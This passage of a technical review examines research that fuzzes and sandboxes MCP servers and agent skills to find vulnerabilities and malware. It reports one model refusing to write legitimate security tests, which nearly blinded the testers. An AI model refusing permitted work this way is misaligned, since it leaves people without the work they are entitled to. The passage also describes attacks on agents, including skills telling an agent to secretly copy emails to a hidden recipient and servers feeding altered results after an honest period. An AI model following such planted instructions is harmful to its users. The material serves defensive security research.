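*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the code instead of the documentation. The system searches MCP servers for paths from a tool's arguments to a sink, an operation with security consequences such as opening a file, starting a process or connecting to a network. It covers three kinds of flaw, in which an unchecked argument ends up in a shell command, a file path or the address of a web request.

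The static stage uses CodeQL, a program for searching source code, to follow each argument through the code. It raises an alert if the argument can reach one of 367 listed functions without passing a recognised safety check. The alert gives only a file and a position in it, so VIPER-MCP runs further searches to find the function that contains the path and, from that, the tool the agent has to call.

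An alert is only a candidate, because the path may be infeasible or the agent may never send a suitable value. VIPER-MCP tries to confirm each alert in a feedback loop.

1. A language model writes four differently worded requests that should lead the agent to the chosen tool and sink.
2. An agent connected to the running server handles each request. Extra code at the sinks records which of them the run reached, and with what values.
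3. A model scores each attempt from 0 to 10 on whether the agent called the right tool, and again on how far the test value got.
4. VIPER-MCP keeps the best attempt and revises it. It changes the wording if the agent chose another tool, or the test value if the agent chose the right tool but the value did not reach the sink.

Whereas AFL++ rewards any new edge, VIPER-MCP rewards progress toward one place in the code that the static stage has already picked out.

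The loop matters because agents sometimes change the values they are given. For example, the lanhu-mcp server has a message tool that expects a web address containing a numeric project ID, and it uses the ID in a file path without checking that it is a number. At first the agent kept putting an ordinary number there, which hid the missing check. A test value did not reach the file operation until the fourth round.

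### What VIPER-MCP confirmed

Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. In each case, the agent called the intended tool, the test value reached the sink, and the researchers could observe the effect. So far, 67 have received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities. The scan doesn't show how common vulnerabilities are, because it covered only three kinds of flaw and VIPER-MCP can confirm a flaw only in a server it can start.

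The researchers assembled 130 servers known to be vulnerable and 130 that two experts had judged free of these flaws, and used them to compare VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners.

| System | Vulnerable servers detected | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |

VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the vulnerable servers, so the 120 detections are only partly an independent test. The flaws in the other 63 servers came from public records. If VIPER-MCP found all 67 again, its ten misses were all among those 63, a miss rate of 16% instead of the reported 7.7%. That would still be far below the other scanners' overall rates of 64% and 73%. According to the paper, the missed flaws were of types VIPER-MCP does not look for, such as SQL injection (unchecked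 input in a database query).

Both stages of VIPER-MCP contributed to its success. Without the searches that link an alert to a tool, it succeeded on 85 servers instead of 120. When it randomly chose which request to revise, instead of choosing by score, it succeeded on 77.

On a random sample of 500 servers, the whole process took an average of 15 minutes per server. The static stage took 83 seconds of that, and most of the rest was spent running the agent and waiting for models to answer. At that rate, scanning 39,884 servers one at a time would take about 14 months, so a scan of this size has to run many in parallel. Spending 15 minutes per server is practical for a company checking a few servers before installing them.

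### Testing through an agent or calling the tool directly

A fuzzer that calls a tool directly controls the exact value the tool receives. If the test goes through an agent, the agent may refuse the request, pick a different tool or rewrite the argument. A test that finds nothing is then harder to interpret, because the intended value may not have reached the tool.

On the directus-mcp server, VIPER-MCP's static stage found a tool that would connect to unsafe addresses, but its agent called the tool with a harmless public address and so did not confirm the flaw. Ananto and colleagues found the same flaw by calling the tool directly with hundreds of hostile values. They also report that the agent's choices varied between runs even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable, so testing the same server twice may give different results.

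Refusals can have an even larger effect. Sun and colleagues tried five models as the agent and the same five as the model that writes and scores the requests. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote and scored them, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers, depending on the agent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had that role, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in two servers at most, because Haiku 4.5 refused to write the tests. Yet as the agent, Haiku 4.5 carried out enough of GPT-5.4 mini's requests to trigger flaws in 83 servers. A tester who used only Haiku 4.5 would have found almost no flaws and could easily have concluded that the servers were safe.

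Calling the tool directly is therefore the better way to learn what the tool itself can do. The result does not depend on one model's caution, which may change with the next update. But a direct call doesn't show whether any realistic request would lead an agent to make it. A confirmed run through an agent does, at least for the model tested, and a developer may take it more seriously than a crash caused by an argument no agent would send.

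An agent can also combine tools in ways that a tester might not think of. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a system that tests whole agent applications. The system found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 applications, and about 83% of the vulnerabilities required more than one tool. Direct tests that call each tool once, in isolation, would miss these multi-tool vulnerabilities, as they would have missed the leak in Anthropic's Git server.

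Calling tools directly and calling them through an agent work well together. ToolFuzz finds failing arguments with direct calls before it involves the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, two of the researchers rechecked 198 automated test cases both ways.

### Deliberately hidden triggers

Neither ToolFuzz nor VIPER-MCP was designed to find deliberately hidden triggers. ToolFuzz bases its tests on a tool's documentation, which describes only what the developer wants users to know. VIPER-MCP looks for accidental flaws that let a caller's value reach a sink. Nothing in either approach would lead to a test with the clock moved past the trigger date in the NuGet packages.

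ToolFuzz could fail to report hidden behavior even when it is easy to trigger. If a tool behaved like the MemTensor plugin, almost any request from ToolFuzz would start the hidden program. The tool would then return a normal answer, and ToolFuzz would record a successful test.

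## ToFu: fuzzing the code of 273 MCP servers

ToFu, which Ananto and colleagues presented in October 2026, is a coverage-guided fuzzer like the one inside ROSA, but it works on agent tools written in Python or JavaScript. It calls each tool directly and, unlike ToolFuzz, examines what the tool did as well as what it returned. It uses a language model only to prepare the tests.

### From a description to a test

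1. ToFu reads the tool's name, its description and the schema of its arguments.
2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, chooses which of 74 checks apply. Each check specifies the kind of argument it is for, some hostile inputs, the rule a safe tool would follow, and the evidence needed to decide. For checks that judge the tool's response, the model also states whether the tool should refuse a bad input, return a harmless fallback such as an empty list, or accept it.
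3. The model writes about 11 seeds per tool by adapting stored examples to the schema. If a tool expects a document, the model can call small programs that build a valid PDF, spreadsheet or archive. It did this for 119 tools.
4. Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, mutates the seeds. ToFu turns the fuzzer's bytes back into arguments that fit the schema, so the tool does not reject most of them as malformed.
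5. While a Python tool runs, 21 tracers record its calls to sinks. The checks examine these records, the tool's answer, and any files or processes it leaves behind.

The model can cause ToFu to miss a bug by leaving out a check, though it never judges whether a run was safe. Eleven checks run on every call, 35 run whenever the relevant evidence appears, and 27 run only if the model selects them. One other check is never used.

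### One file path, from description to verdict

Suppose a notes tool has a text argument called "path", described as a file within the workspace, and the workspace is the folder /work/notes. The schema allows any text, and only the description limits the argument to that folder. A fuzzer that used the schema alone would have no basis for reporting an error if the tool opened a file outside the folder.

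From the name and description, the model selects the path check and sets the rule that the tool must refuse a path leading out of the workspace. It also writes seeds that break the rule, such as "../private.txt", where the two dots stand for the folder above. If the tool opens a file, a tracer records the path. ToFu works out the file's true location, following any links, and tests whether it is inside the workspace. (The tester has to tell ToFu which folder that is, because the description doesn't.)

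In a second check, which can give a different result from the first, ToFu reports a violation if the path breaks the rule and the tool still returns without an error.

| Path supplied | What the tool does | Check on the file opened | Check on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| todo.txt | Returns the file | Passes | Passes |
| ../private.txt | Refuses | Nothing to check | Passes |
| ../private.txt | Returns /work/private.txt | Violation | Violation |
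| ../private.txt | Opens /work/private.txt, then reports an error | Violation | Passes |
| ../private.txt | Ignores the dots and returns /work/notes/private.txt | Passes | Violation |

In the last row, the tool has stayed inside its folder and done no harm, but ToFu would still report it, so a person has to review the reports. False reports are a greater problem for JavaScript tools, where ToFu has to rely on the outcome because the tracers work only inside Python programs.

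That was enough to find a flaw in a JavaScript tool that takes screenshots of web pages. The tool's description asks for a web page's URL, but its code accepted any URL. When ToFu supplied the URL of a file on the server's disk, the tool returned an image of the file's contents. Ananto and colleagues reproduced the result by hand.

### From 482 servers to 253 bugs

The researchers started with 13,875 entries in MCPCorpus, a public dataset of MCP servers. They kept Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars and found tools in the source code of 1,404 of them.

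| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Source code contains at least one tool | 1,404 |
| Installed and listed its tools | 482 |
| Executed at least one call | 417 |
| Returned at least one success | 273 |
| Flagged by ToFu (508 candidate bugs) | 147 |
| Confirmed by hand (253 bugs) | 118 |

For 326 of the 508 candidates, ToFu directly recorded the dangerous operation or found the hostile text in the tool's response. For the other 182, it inferred a problem because the tool accepted a bad input. The researchers then reproduced the bugs and read the code. They dismissed 103 candidates as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates.

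| What the tool does | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Returns hostile text unchanged in its answer | 115 |
| Opens a file outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Copies line breaks from the input into a log | 58 |
| Connects to an address it should refuse | 7 |
| Reads a sensitive file and sends it out | 5 |
| Lets the input run as a system command | 3 |
| Leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

More than two thirds of the bugs involve returned text or log entries, and these bugs are often minor. Returned text can be dangerous if a browser displays it, for example, but many agents never open it in a browser. The other 80 bugs matter more for deciding which calls need approval.

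Ananto and colleagues added the check for returned text, and the one for sending out sensitive files, after a run revealed problems that none of their existing checks covered. ToFu could easily miss other kinds of flaw because it has no checks for them.

Four servers affected the test machine during fuzzing. UltimateCoderMCP deleted files outside its workspace, obsidian-mcp followed a path out of its document folder, tmux-mcp closed terminal sessions it had not opened, and DesktopCommanderMCP started new processes without limit. The researchers cite these incidents as a reason to run such tests in a sandbox. The deletion also directly supports an approval rule. ToFu has tracers for opening and writing files but lists none specifically for deleting them, so a tester who cares about deletions should also compare the files before and after the run.

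### Servers without their credentials

Of the 482 servers that installed and listed their tools, 209 never returned a successful call. Ananto and colleagues attribute this to missing credentials, missing services and crashes at startup.

Many of the 273 remaining servers were only partly usable. ToFu called all 123 tools of a server for Sitecore, a system for managing websites, but all except one failed at login. A server for Google Workspace also had just one working tool, because the test machine had no Google account. In one full run over all 273 servers, ToFu executed 1,507 tools, fewer than half of the 3,405 the researchers had found in the code.

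If a tool cannot log in, the code that sends an email or deletes a calendar entry stays dormant whatever the arguments are. The log then looks like that of a harmless tool, unless the tester notices that every call failed.

Other studies have had the same difficulty. *From REST to MCP* (2025) examined 87 servers that connect agents to web services and found that 42 use an API key, a kind of password that the service issues to each customer. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tried to use 1,520 servers from the directory Smithery. The researchers could connect to 627 without buying anything or obtaining a specific key, and 416 of those had at least one tool that returned real data. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, 35 of 91 repositories completed a short scan. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed at startup, and six failed or timed out during a call.

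Some of these failures can be repaired. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MCPZoo*, used an AI agent to install servers, read the error messages and try again. By December 2025 they had 16,356 running servers out of 129,059 collected, many of which were duplicates. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of the collection has more than 37,288. But Wu and colleagues counted a server as running once it started and listed its tools, which the Sitecore server could also do.

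A tester can create accounts for the services a tool needs, which takes time and sometimes money, or simulate the services instead. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to answer each request in place of a missing program. The system was built for microservices (small programs that call one another over a network), not for MCP servers. Each answer takes about three seconds, so a tool that makes one request per call could run only about 20 times a minute. The simulated answers may also differ from real ones. If a tool deletes something after receiving a simulated answer, the tester therefore needs to confirm the deletion with the real service, just as a deletion reached by forcing a branch needs to be confirmed with a valid input.

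### Comparison with five other systems

Ananto and colleagues ran five other systems on the same 273 servers: ToolFuzz, VIPER-MCP, Cisco's MCP Scanner, CodeQL, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which reviewed each tool.

| System | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | 118 | – | A person confirmed that the tool handles some input unsafely |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 | The tool failed or gave an agent a wrong answer |
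| VIPER-MCP, static stage | 48 | 36 | An argument may reach a sink |
| VIPER-MCP, agent stage | 11 | 7 | An agent's call reached the sink with a test value |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 46 | 23 | The description or code looks risky |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 | The code matches a known pattern of weakness |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 | The model judged a tool to be unsafe |

ToFu's count includes only servers with confirmed bugs, and it was 147 before the manual review. The paper reports no similar review of all the other systems' flags, so these counts do not rank the systems.

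Results differed widely on the Google Workspace server, where CodeQL raised 59 alerts, Cisco's scanner raised five, and ToFu found nothing. CodeQL's alerts were for problems such as writing sensitive values to a log. Cisco's scanner looks for wording that indicates a capability, such as a tool name that mentions sending email. Neither set of alerts shows that a bad argument would cause harm. ToFu's result is also weak evidence that the server is safe, because nearly all the tools had failed at login.

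On another server, VIPER-MCP's agent got a tool to run a system command, and VIPER-MCP counted this as a confirmed flaw. ToFu had called the same tool more than 2,000 times without an alert. The tool is meant to run AppleScript, a language for controlling a Mac, so its users expect it to run commands, and it is reasonable not to call this a bug. But a tool that can run any command should need approval, so a clean result from ToFu would be a poor reason to remove the approval prompt.

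Chen and colleagues found similar disagreement among existing scanners on a much larger scale. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers in the collection as risky, but fewer than half of the sampled alerts were correct.

Between them, the five other systems flagged 198 of ToFu's 273 servers, including 110 of the 118 that ToFu flagged and 88 that it did not. In about 63% of those 88, ToFu never reached the tool's own logic because the server failed to start, hung, or rejected every input over a missing credential, a schema error or the wrong format. Some problems, such as settings that let too many websites contact the server, leave nothing for a test run to record, so ToFu would have missed them even in working servers. These problems account for about a fifth of the servers that only static systems flagged.

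### Coverage that levels off

ToFu normally fuzzes each tool for 60 seconds. The researchers also fuzzed 34 servers for 24 hours each to see what more time would add. In these long runs, 73% of tools reached 90% of their final coverage within the first minute.

Final coverage here means the coverage at the end of the run, which may be a small part of the program. For example, a tool that rejects every input at login reaches its final coverage almost immediately.

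Some tools did need longer. Coverage of one that compares players in a fantasy football league rose from 187 edges after a minute to 495 by the end, so a normal run would have covered only 38% as many edges as the long one. The researchers published coverage curves for eight tools, chosen to show different patterns. Five gained coverage after the first minute, but none gained any after about an hour.

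Edge counts are useful for following one tool over time but not for comparing tools. For Python, ToFu counts edges in the server's code and in the libraries loaded with it. For JavaScript, it counts blocks of code in the server's own files, up to 1,024 per tool. A tool with 495 edges may therefore be less thoroughly tested than one with 200.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake et al., 2025) explains why a plateau is a poor substitute for full coverage. Finding new behaviour becomes exponentially harder as fuzzing continues, so a long period without progress does not mean that the fuzzer has found everything. For most real programs, nobody knows how much of the code is reachable.

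Researchers have tried to estimate this amount with methods that biologists use to work out how many species a survey has missed. They divide the fuzzing run into intervals and note which parts of the program ran in each. If many parts ran in only one interval, others probably have not run yet. Liyanage and colleagues set out a plan for testing 12 of these methods, and warn that the methods rely on assumptions that may not hold for real software, such as the assumption that the unexplored code is about as complicated as the rest.

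Any such estimate would fail if the fuzzer lacked a required password. The code behind the login cannot run in any interval, so the data contain no sign of it. In *Beyond the Coverage Plateau*, Gao, Pham and colleagues call the obstacles that cause a plateau "fuzz blockers". The tester has to remove this one, because waiting longer will not get past it.

ToFu found 231 of the 253 confirmed bugs (91%) within its normal 60 seconds per tool, and longer runs found the other 22 after between 111 seconds and 70 minutes. Only 34 of the 273 servers had a longer run, so the 91% figure may overstate how complete the short run is. On those 34 servers, 80% of the confirmed bugs first appeared within a minute.

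### What each part contributes

The researchers then removed parts of ToFu one at a time. They did not review the results by hand, so the figures are for candidate bugs.

| Version of ToFu | Candidate bugs | Change from the average full run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, three runs | 436, 428 and 427 | – |
| A fixed program writes the seeds | 396 | −8% |
| The model does not choose checks | 311 | −28% |
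| No language model at all | 293 | −32% |
| No seeds | 244 | −43% |

Without a language model, ToFu still reported 293 candidates, about two thirds as many as the full system. But 289 of them involved returned text or log entries, and none were path bugs, while the full system found at least 100 path bugs in every run. Comparing only the totals therefore understates how much the model's choice of checks matters for finding serious bugs.

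Seeds made the largest difference to the number of tools executed. Without them, the fuzzer executed only 1,258 tools, about 240 fewer than the full system. Most of that loss disappeared when a fixed program supplied the seeds, so having valid starting inputs seems to matter more than having a model write them.

Running all 74 checks on every tool hardly affected the speed, but it more than doubled the number of reports. On the tools that only this version flagged, more than 90% of the reports were false. This version also found 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed, including five in a JavaScript server for WordPress, where the model had chosen a check that works only in Python.

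The three full runs found similar numbers of candidates, but not all the same ones. Only 342 candidates appeared in all three runs, and any two runs shared 75% to 81% of the candidates that either had found. ToFu reused the model's stored answers each time, so only the fuzzer's random choices caused this variation. A tester who gets a clean result from one 60-second run should repeat the run before relying on the result.

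### Hidden triggers and earlier calls

ToFu looks for unsafe handling of arguments, not for logic bombs. Like ROSA, it varies the input but not the date or the machine. The model writes the seeds from the tool's description and schema, without seeing the tool's code. If a hidden trigger were a particular number that appeared only in the code, the fuzzer would have to guess it.

ToFu ran about 43 executions a second, or about 2,580 in 60 seconds. A 60-second run that had to guess a 32-bit value blindly, like the four letters RIFF in the earlier example, would succeed about 6 times in 10 million. Even a 24-hour run, with about 3.7 million executions, would succeed less than once in a thousand.

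ToFu might not report harmful code even if that code ran on every call and was easy to trigger. Its tracers can record a network connection from a Python tool, but its checks look for particular patterns, such as a connection to a private address or the reading of a sensitive file just before data is sent out. The MemTensor plugin was written for JavaScript, and ToFu has no JavaScript tracers.

ToFu also tests each call separately. Ananto and colleagues acknowledge that one tool may create something that another changes or deletes, and that a bug in the second may appear only after the first has run. They suggest matching one tool's outputs to another's arguments, for example when the first returns an identifier that the second requires, but leave this for later work.

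*ChainFuzzer* already does something similar for whole agent applications. It starts with the tools that contain a sink and works backwards to others that could supply their input. In 20 applications with 998 tools in total, it found 2,388 sequences to test. Some of the connections are indirect, as when one tool saves a downloaded file and another later runs it.

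## Sandbox studies of agent skills and servers: what short runs leave unseen

ToFu can call a tool directly because a tool is a program with declared arguments. A skill may contain programs too, but its written instructions have no effect until an agent reads and acts on them. To test the instructions, someone has to run an agent and watch what it does.

### Branches in written instructions

Suppose a harmless skill for preparing reports includes the instruction "If the folder looks cluttered, move the older drafts to the archive." This is a branch with a side effect, but the agent evaluates the condition, not a program. It decides whether, say, five drafts count as clutter and which of them are old. One model might move the files and another might not, and the same model might decide differently on a second run.

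A coverage tool cannot measure this branch. It could report that every line of the skill's scripts ran even though the agent never touched the archive. A log of the files the agent opened would not be enough either, because an agent can open the instruction file without following everything in it. A system like X-Force cannot make the agent take the other branch, since there is no jump in the code to override. The tester can only change the folder, the request or the model and see whether the agent behaves differently.

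Much of the harm in malicious skills lies in their written instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports 632 separate problems in 157 malicious skills, of which 532 (84.2%) were in the main instruction file and only 8.5% were in scripts. Some of the 532 are commands for the agent to run rather than plain English. But the harmful part of one email skill is a few sentences that tell the agent to add a hidden recipient to outgoing messages and not to mention it. A test that only asked the agent to summarise an inbox would probably not have exposed it.

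### Sixty seconds per skill

The same researchers had started with 98,380 skills collected from two public registries in January 2026. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords from the program's environment, and used the OpenAI model GPT-5.2 to look for manipulative instructions. They then ran every skill that matched in a container with fake credentials, to detect whether the skill sent any out.

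Each run stopped after 60 seconds, but the researchers varied the inputs. They started each skill through its documented entry points, had GPT-5.2 write a typical, an unusual and a hostile request, and invoked the skill three to five times.

| Stage | Skills |
|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 |
| Did something suspicious in the sandbox | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 |

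The evidence against the 157 is strong, and the registries removed all of them after the researchers reported them. That leaves 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. Of these, 605 behaved suspiciously in the sandbox, but most turned out to be legitimate tools such as credential managers and security testing programs. The other 3,525 showed no suspicious behavior.

The paper is inconsistent about how many of the 4,130 are dormant malware. According to an appendix, the number is unknown. Elsewhere, the researchers report reviewing a random sample of 413 and classifying 93.2% as malware whose trigger conditions the sandbox had not met, 4.9% as legitimate security tools, and 1.9% as attacks that store something in one session and run it in a later one.

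The 93.2% figure is hard to believe. If it held for all 4,130, there would be about 3,850 dormant malicious skills, and more than 90% of the skills that matched a pattern would be malicious. But the researchers ran the skills in a sandbox because harmless skills match the same patterns. They also report no run that triggered any of the sampled skills. A sensitive operation behind a condition is usually harmless, at least in the Android apps that *HiSenDroid* examined, so finding one in a skill doesn't show that the skill is malicious. The number of dormant malicious skills is probably unknown, as the appendix says.

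The paper also reports a precision of 99.6% for the whole process, meaning that nearly everything it flags is malicious. This figure doesn't cover the dormant skills, because the 150 malicious skills in that test came from the 157 already confirmed, all of which had misbehaved within the time limit.

The limit was short to keep total sandbox time manageable. Running each of the 4,287 candidates for one minute takes about 71 hours of sandbox time, while running each for an hour would take almost six months, although a tester can run many sandboxes in parallel.

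A longer run would help with only some triggers. A two-hour run would outlast a delay like Sharp7Extend's, but it would not reach a date in 2028. Two of the malicious skills activate only on a particular codeword, so a longer run would not trigger them either.

### A benchmark that requires visible behaviour

Short runs also affect which skills researchers can use to test their scanners. *MalSkillBench* contains 3,944 malicious skills, including 3,214 written by a language model. The researchers wanted evidence that each generated skill was malicious, so they included it only after a sandbox run.

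1. The model writes a skill and a list of the behaviours that should appear when it runs.
2. A coding agent in a sandbox receives a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose. The run lasts at most 360 seconds.
3. A program compares the list with the recorded files, processes and connections, or with the agent's answer if the attack consists only of written instructions. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, also judges whether the behaviours appeared.
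4. If at least one behaviour appeared, the skill enters the benchmark. If none did, the first model receives an explanation and writes a new version. After three unsuccessful rewrites, the researchers discard the skill.

This rule makes the labels more reliable, but it also excludes dormant skills. The system would reject a generated skill that needed a certain date, a second session, or a file the sandbox lacks, just as it rejects one that doesn't work. The rewriting strengthens this effect, because a version that acts immediately is more likely to pass than one that still waits.

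The paper does not discuss this bias, which follows from the admission rule, or report how many of the discarded skills were dormant. It classifies skills by where the attack is, what it does and how it fits into the surrounding skill, but not by what triggers it. A scanner could therefore get a perfect score on the generated skills without being able to detect dormant ones.

Skills that relied on written instructions alone passed the filter less often than skills with harmful code (75.8% versus 94.5%), partly because agents often did not follow the instructions. They made up 414 of the 543 failures among 3,757 candidates. A skill in this group also passes if the agent notices the harmful instruction and refuses to follow it, so admission does not always mean that the harm occurred, and a stricter rule would have lowered the group's pass rate further.

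Most of the remaining skills (703) came from public registries. Two researchers confirmed that these were malicious by reading them and did not require a sandbox run, so some could be dormant. But the collection is narrow, since two accounts published 81% of it and 86.3% of the skills include instructions to install a fake prerequisite.

The mix of samples can greatly change how good a scanner appears. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of the skills from public registries but only 21.6% of the whole benchmark. Adding a large group of dormant skills might well change the rankings again, especially for scanners that depend on a sandbox.

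### Runtime evidence from a single run

A scanner can combine sandbox runs with a language model that reads the skill. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much the runtime evidence adds to that reading. They assembled 700 skills and set aside 140 of them, 80 malicious and 60 harmless, for the final test.

In the sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 examined each skill and ran it on dummy inputs for up to 300 seconds. It was prompted to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped and why. Other programs recorded system calls, network traffic and file changes. A separate group of agents, led by the open model Qwen3.5 122B, then used the evidence to decide whether the skill was malicious.

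The researchers compared four combinations of evidence using F1, a measure that accounts for both precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious skills that the system flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Using all the evidence, the system flagged 73 skills, of which 68 were malicious, for a precision of 0.93. There were 80 malicious skills in total, so its recall was 0.85. Its F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was 0.89.

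| Evidence | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious skills missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 21 of 60 | 26 of 80 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static findings | 3 of 60 | 52 of 80 | 0.50 |
| Contents and runtime evidence | 5 of 60 | 17 of 80 | 0.85 |
| All three | 5 of 60 | 12 of 80 | 0.89 |

Runtime evidence made the largest difference. Without it, static findings from tens of thousands of general rules for spotting suspicious code made the agents much more cautious, and the number of missed skills doubled. When the agents also had runtime evidence, the static findings helped them catch five more malicious skills, a small number on which to base a conclusion.

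The rise from 0.70 to 0.85 probably overstates what running a skill contributes. Claude Opus 4.8 read the skill's files before trying them, and an instruction it refused to carry out could still count as runtime evidence. Some of the gain may therefore come from a second, probably stronger, model reading the skill. The researchers did not test that model's reading separately from the run.

The choice of malicious skills may also have helped. Half of those in the collection of 700 came from MalSkillBench, where most malicious skills had already misbehaved in one sandbox and so were more likely than dormant skills to misbehave in another.

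Truong-Le and colleagues examined one of the five false alarms, a skill called research-lookup. Its set-up instructions download and run a script from the vendor, and it sends an API key to the service it uses. The sandbox gave it a risk score of 27.5, below the threshold of 35, and one of the agents' own findings described the installation command as harmless. The final verdict was still malware, with a score of 92 out of 100. The agents introduced the error when they interpreted the log.

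As with Difuzer, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones in a registry with few malicious skills. At the same error rates, if the 157 skills confirmed as malicious were the only malicious ones among the earlier study's 98,380, the system would find about 133 of them and also flag about 8,200 harmless skills.

Truong-Le and colleagues warn that they ran each skill only once and reused the same log for both tests that included runtime evidence. The agent might try different actions in another run, and the agents that give the verdict might interpret the same log differently if they read it again. The results therefore do not show how stable the system is.

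This warning matters most for written instructions. If an agent follows a particular instruction in one run out of four, a single run has a 75% chance of missing it, and eight independent runs have about a 10% chance of all missing it. Repetition does not help if the condition that triggers the instruction is never true in the sandbox, so the tester also has to change the sandbox environment.

In a smaller comparison from March 2026, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers (*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*). Its static analysis flagged two, while its sandbox, which sent hostile inputs and recorded system calls, flagged all nine.

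The static analysis supported only Python, and the seven servers it missed were all in JavaScript, so the result does not clearly favor the sandbox. The sandbox also gave five of those seven the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages. The score may reflect something that any JavaScript server does when it starts. The researchers could have settled this by testing a few safe servers, but they did not.

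### Listing a server's tools twice

Even a thorough test covers only the software as it was on the day of the test. The MemTensor attackers added their harmful program to a plugin that users already had. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier case, the postmark-mcp package, which behaved properly for fifteen versions before a 2025 update began sending message data to an outside address. A skill's behavior can also change after testing. In June 2026, the publishers of a test skill replaced the content it linked to after the skill had passed review.

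A user who installs a package can keep the approved version until the next one has been tested. But a remote server's operator can change the code at any time without the user installing anything, so the user can notice a change only by checking the server again.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) included a simple check of this kind in its July 2026 survey of public MCP servers. The testing program, Corvus, requests a server's list of tools and records each tool's name and a fingerprint of its argument schema. It requests the list again 30 seconds later, or after calling one of the tools. If the lists differ, Corvus reports the server, unless the server has sent the protocol's notification for such changes.

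Padilla does not report how many servers changed their tool lists. The paper's audit of 414 servers found some form of tool poisoning in 47, but that category also covers hidden instructions in tool descriptions and attempts to register fake tools. The number of servers with changed lists could therefore be anywhere from zero to 47. None of the paper's three detailed case studies involves a changed list.

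The check would also miss a server that changes its tools after an hour, or one that keeps every name and schema the same while the code behind them starts to do something else. Corvus ignores announced changes, which is reasonable for detecting deception, but someone who approved the old tool may still want to examine the new one.

Because the check needs only a few requests, a user could save the list at approval and compare it with the current one daily, instead of relying on a 30-second interval. But many servers do not stay available for long. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Padilla warns that a server may reappear at a different address, and a tester might then not realise it is the same one.

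### Servers that change after honest service

TrustShiftProbe deals with changes that a comparison of tool lists would miss. The server's tools keep their names, descriptions and schemas, and only the results change. The server returns unaltered results for the first few calls, then starts altering them after a set number of calls.

The benchmark has 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine kinds of alteration and four areas of work (financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and managing code repositories). In one kind of alteration, the server reverses the meaning of a result, for example by reporting that an available product is out of stock. In others, it returns genuine data about the wrong company, withholds data or tries to make the agent reveal secrets.

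Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested six agents, allowing each up to 15 tool calls per task. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer reflected the manipulation and the agent did not point it out. They left out sessions in which the agent never received an altered result. The second column of figures shows the results with SHIELD, the researchers' monitoring program.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks | With the monitor |
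|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 41.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.8% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.9% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| o4-mini | 69.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 | 60.2% | 40.7% |
| Average | 69.5% | 42.7% |

Every agent accepted the altered results more often than not, but attempts to obtain secrets from the user's machine succeeded in only 5% to 11% of sessions. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to resist suspicious instructions in a tool's output, but that the models still treat ordinary data from a tool as true.

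They also argue that the agents trust the server because of the honest period. The benchmark does not establish this, since the paper reports no results for servers that alter their answers from the first call. The agents might have accepted false data from those servers just as readily.

The cause makes little difference to someone testing a server before approving it. If the test ends while the server is still behaving normally, the log will show a normal server. The tester can make more calls, but no fixed number guarantees that this period is over.

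SHIELD learns what the server's normal responses look like during the honest period and checks later ones against them, so it does not need the right answers. It looks for missing fields, empty results and numbers far outside the earlier range. It can also use a language model to check whether a response is plausible. If a response looks wrong enough, SHIELD blocks it before it reaches the agent.

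SHIELD worked best when the alteration changed the form or range of the data. It reduced the success rate from 87.9% to 38.3% for reversed meanings and from 77.1% to 40.5% for numbers that gradually drifted. The rate fell only from 90.6% to 74.0% for genuine data about the wrong company or project, which looks normal except that it answers a different question.

The success rate fell from 70.6% to 26.8% in web browsing, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for code repositories. Responses about repositories are large and contain many fields, which makes it harder to define what is normal.

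When a server withheld data, SHIELD could detect the empty response but not supply the missing data. The attack succeeded in nearly every session, with or without the monitor. Stopping early is still useful because the user learns which server failed and the agent does not keep trying. Completing the task would require a second source for the same data.

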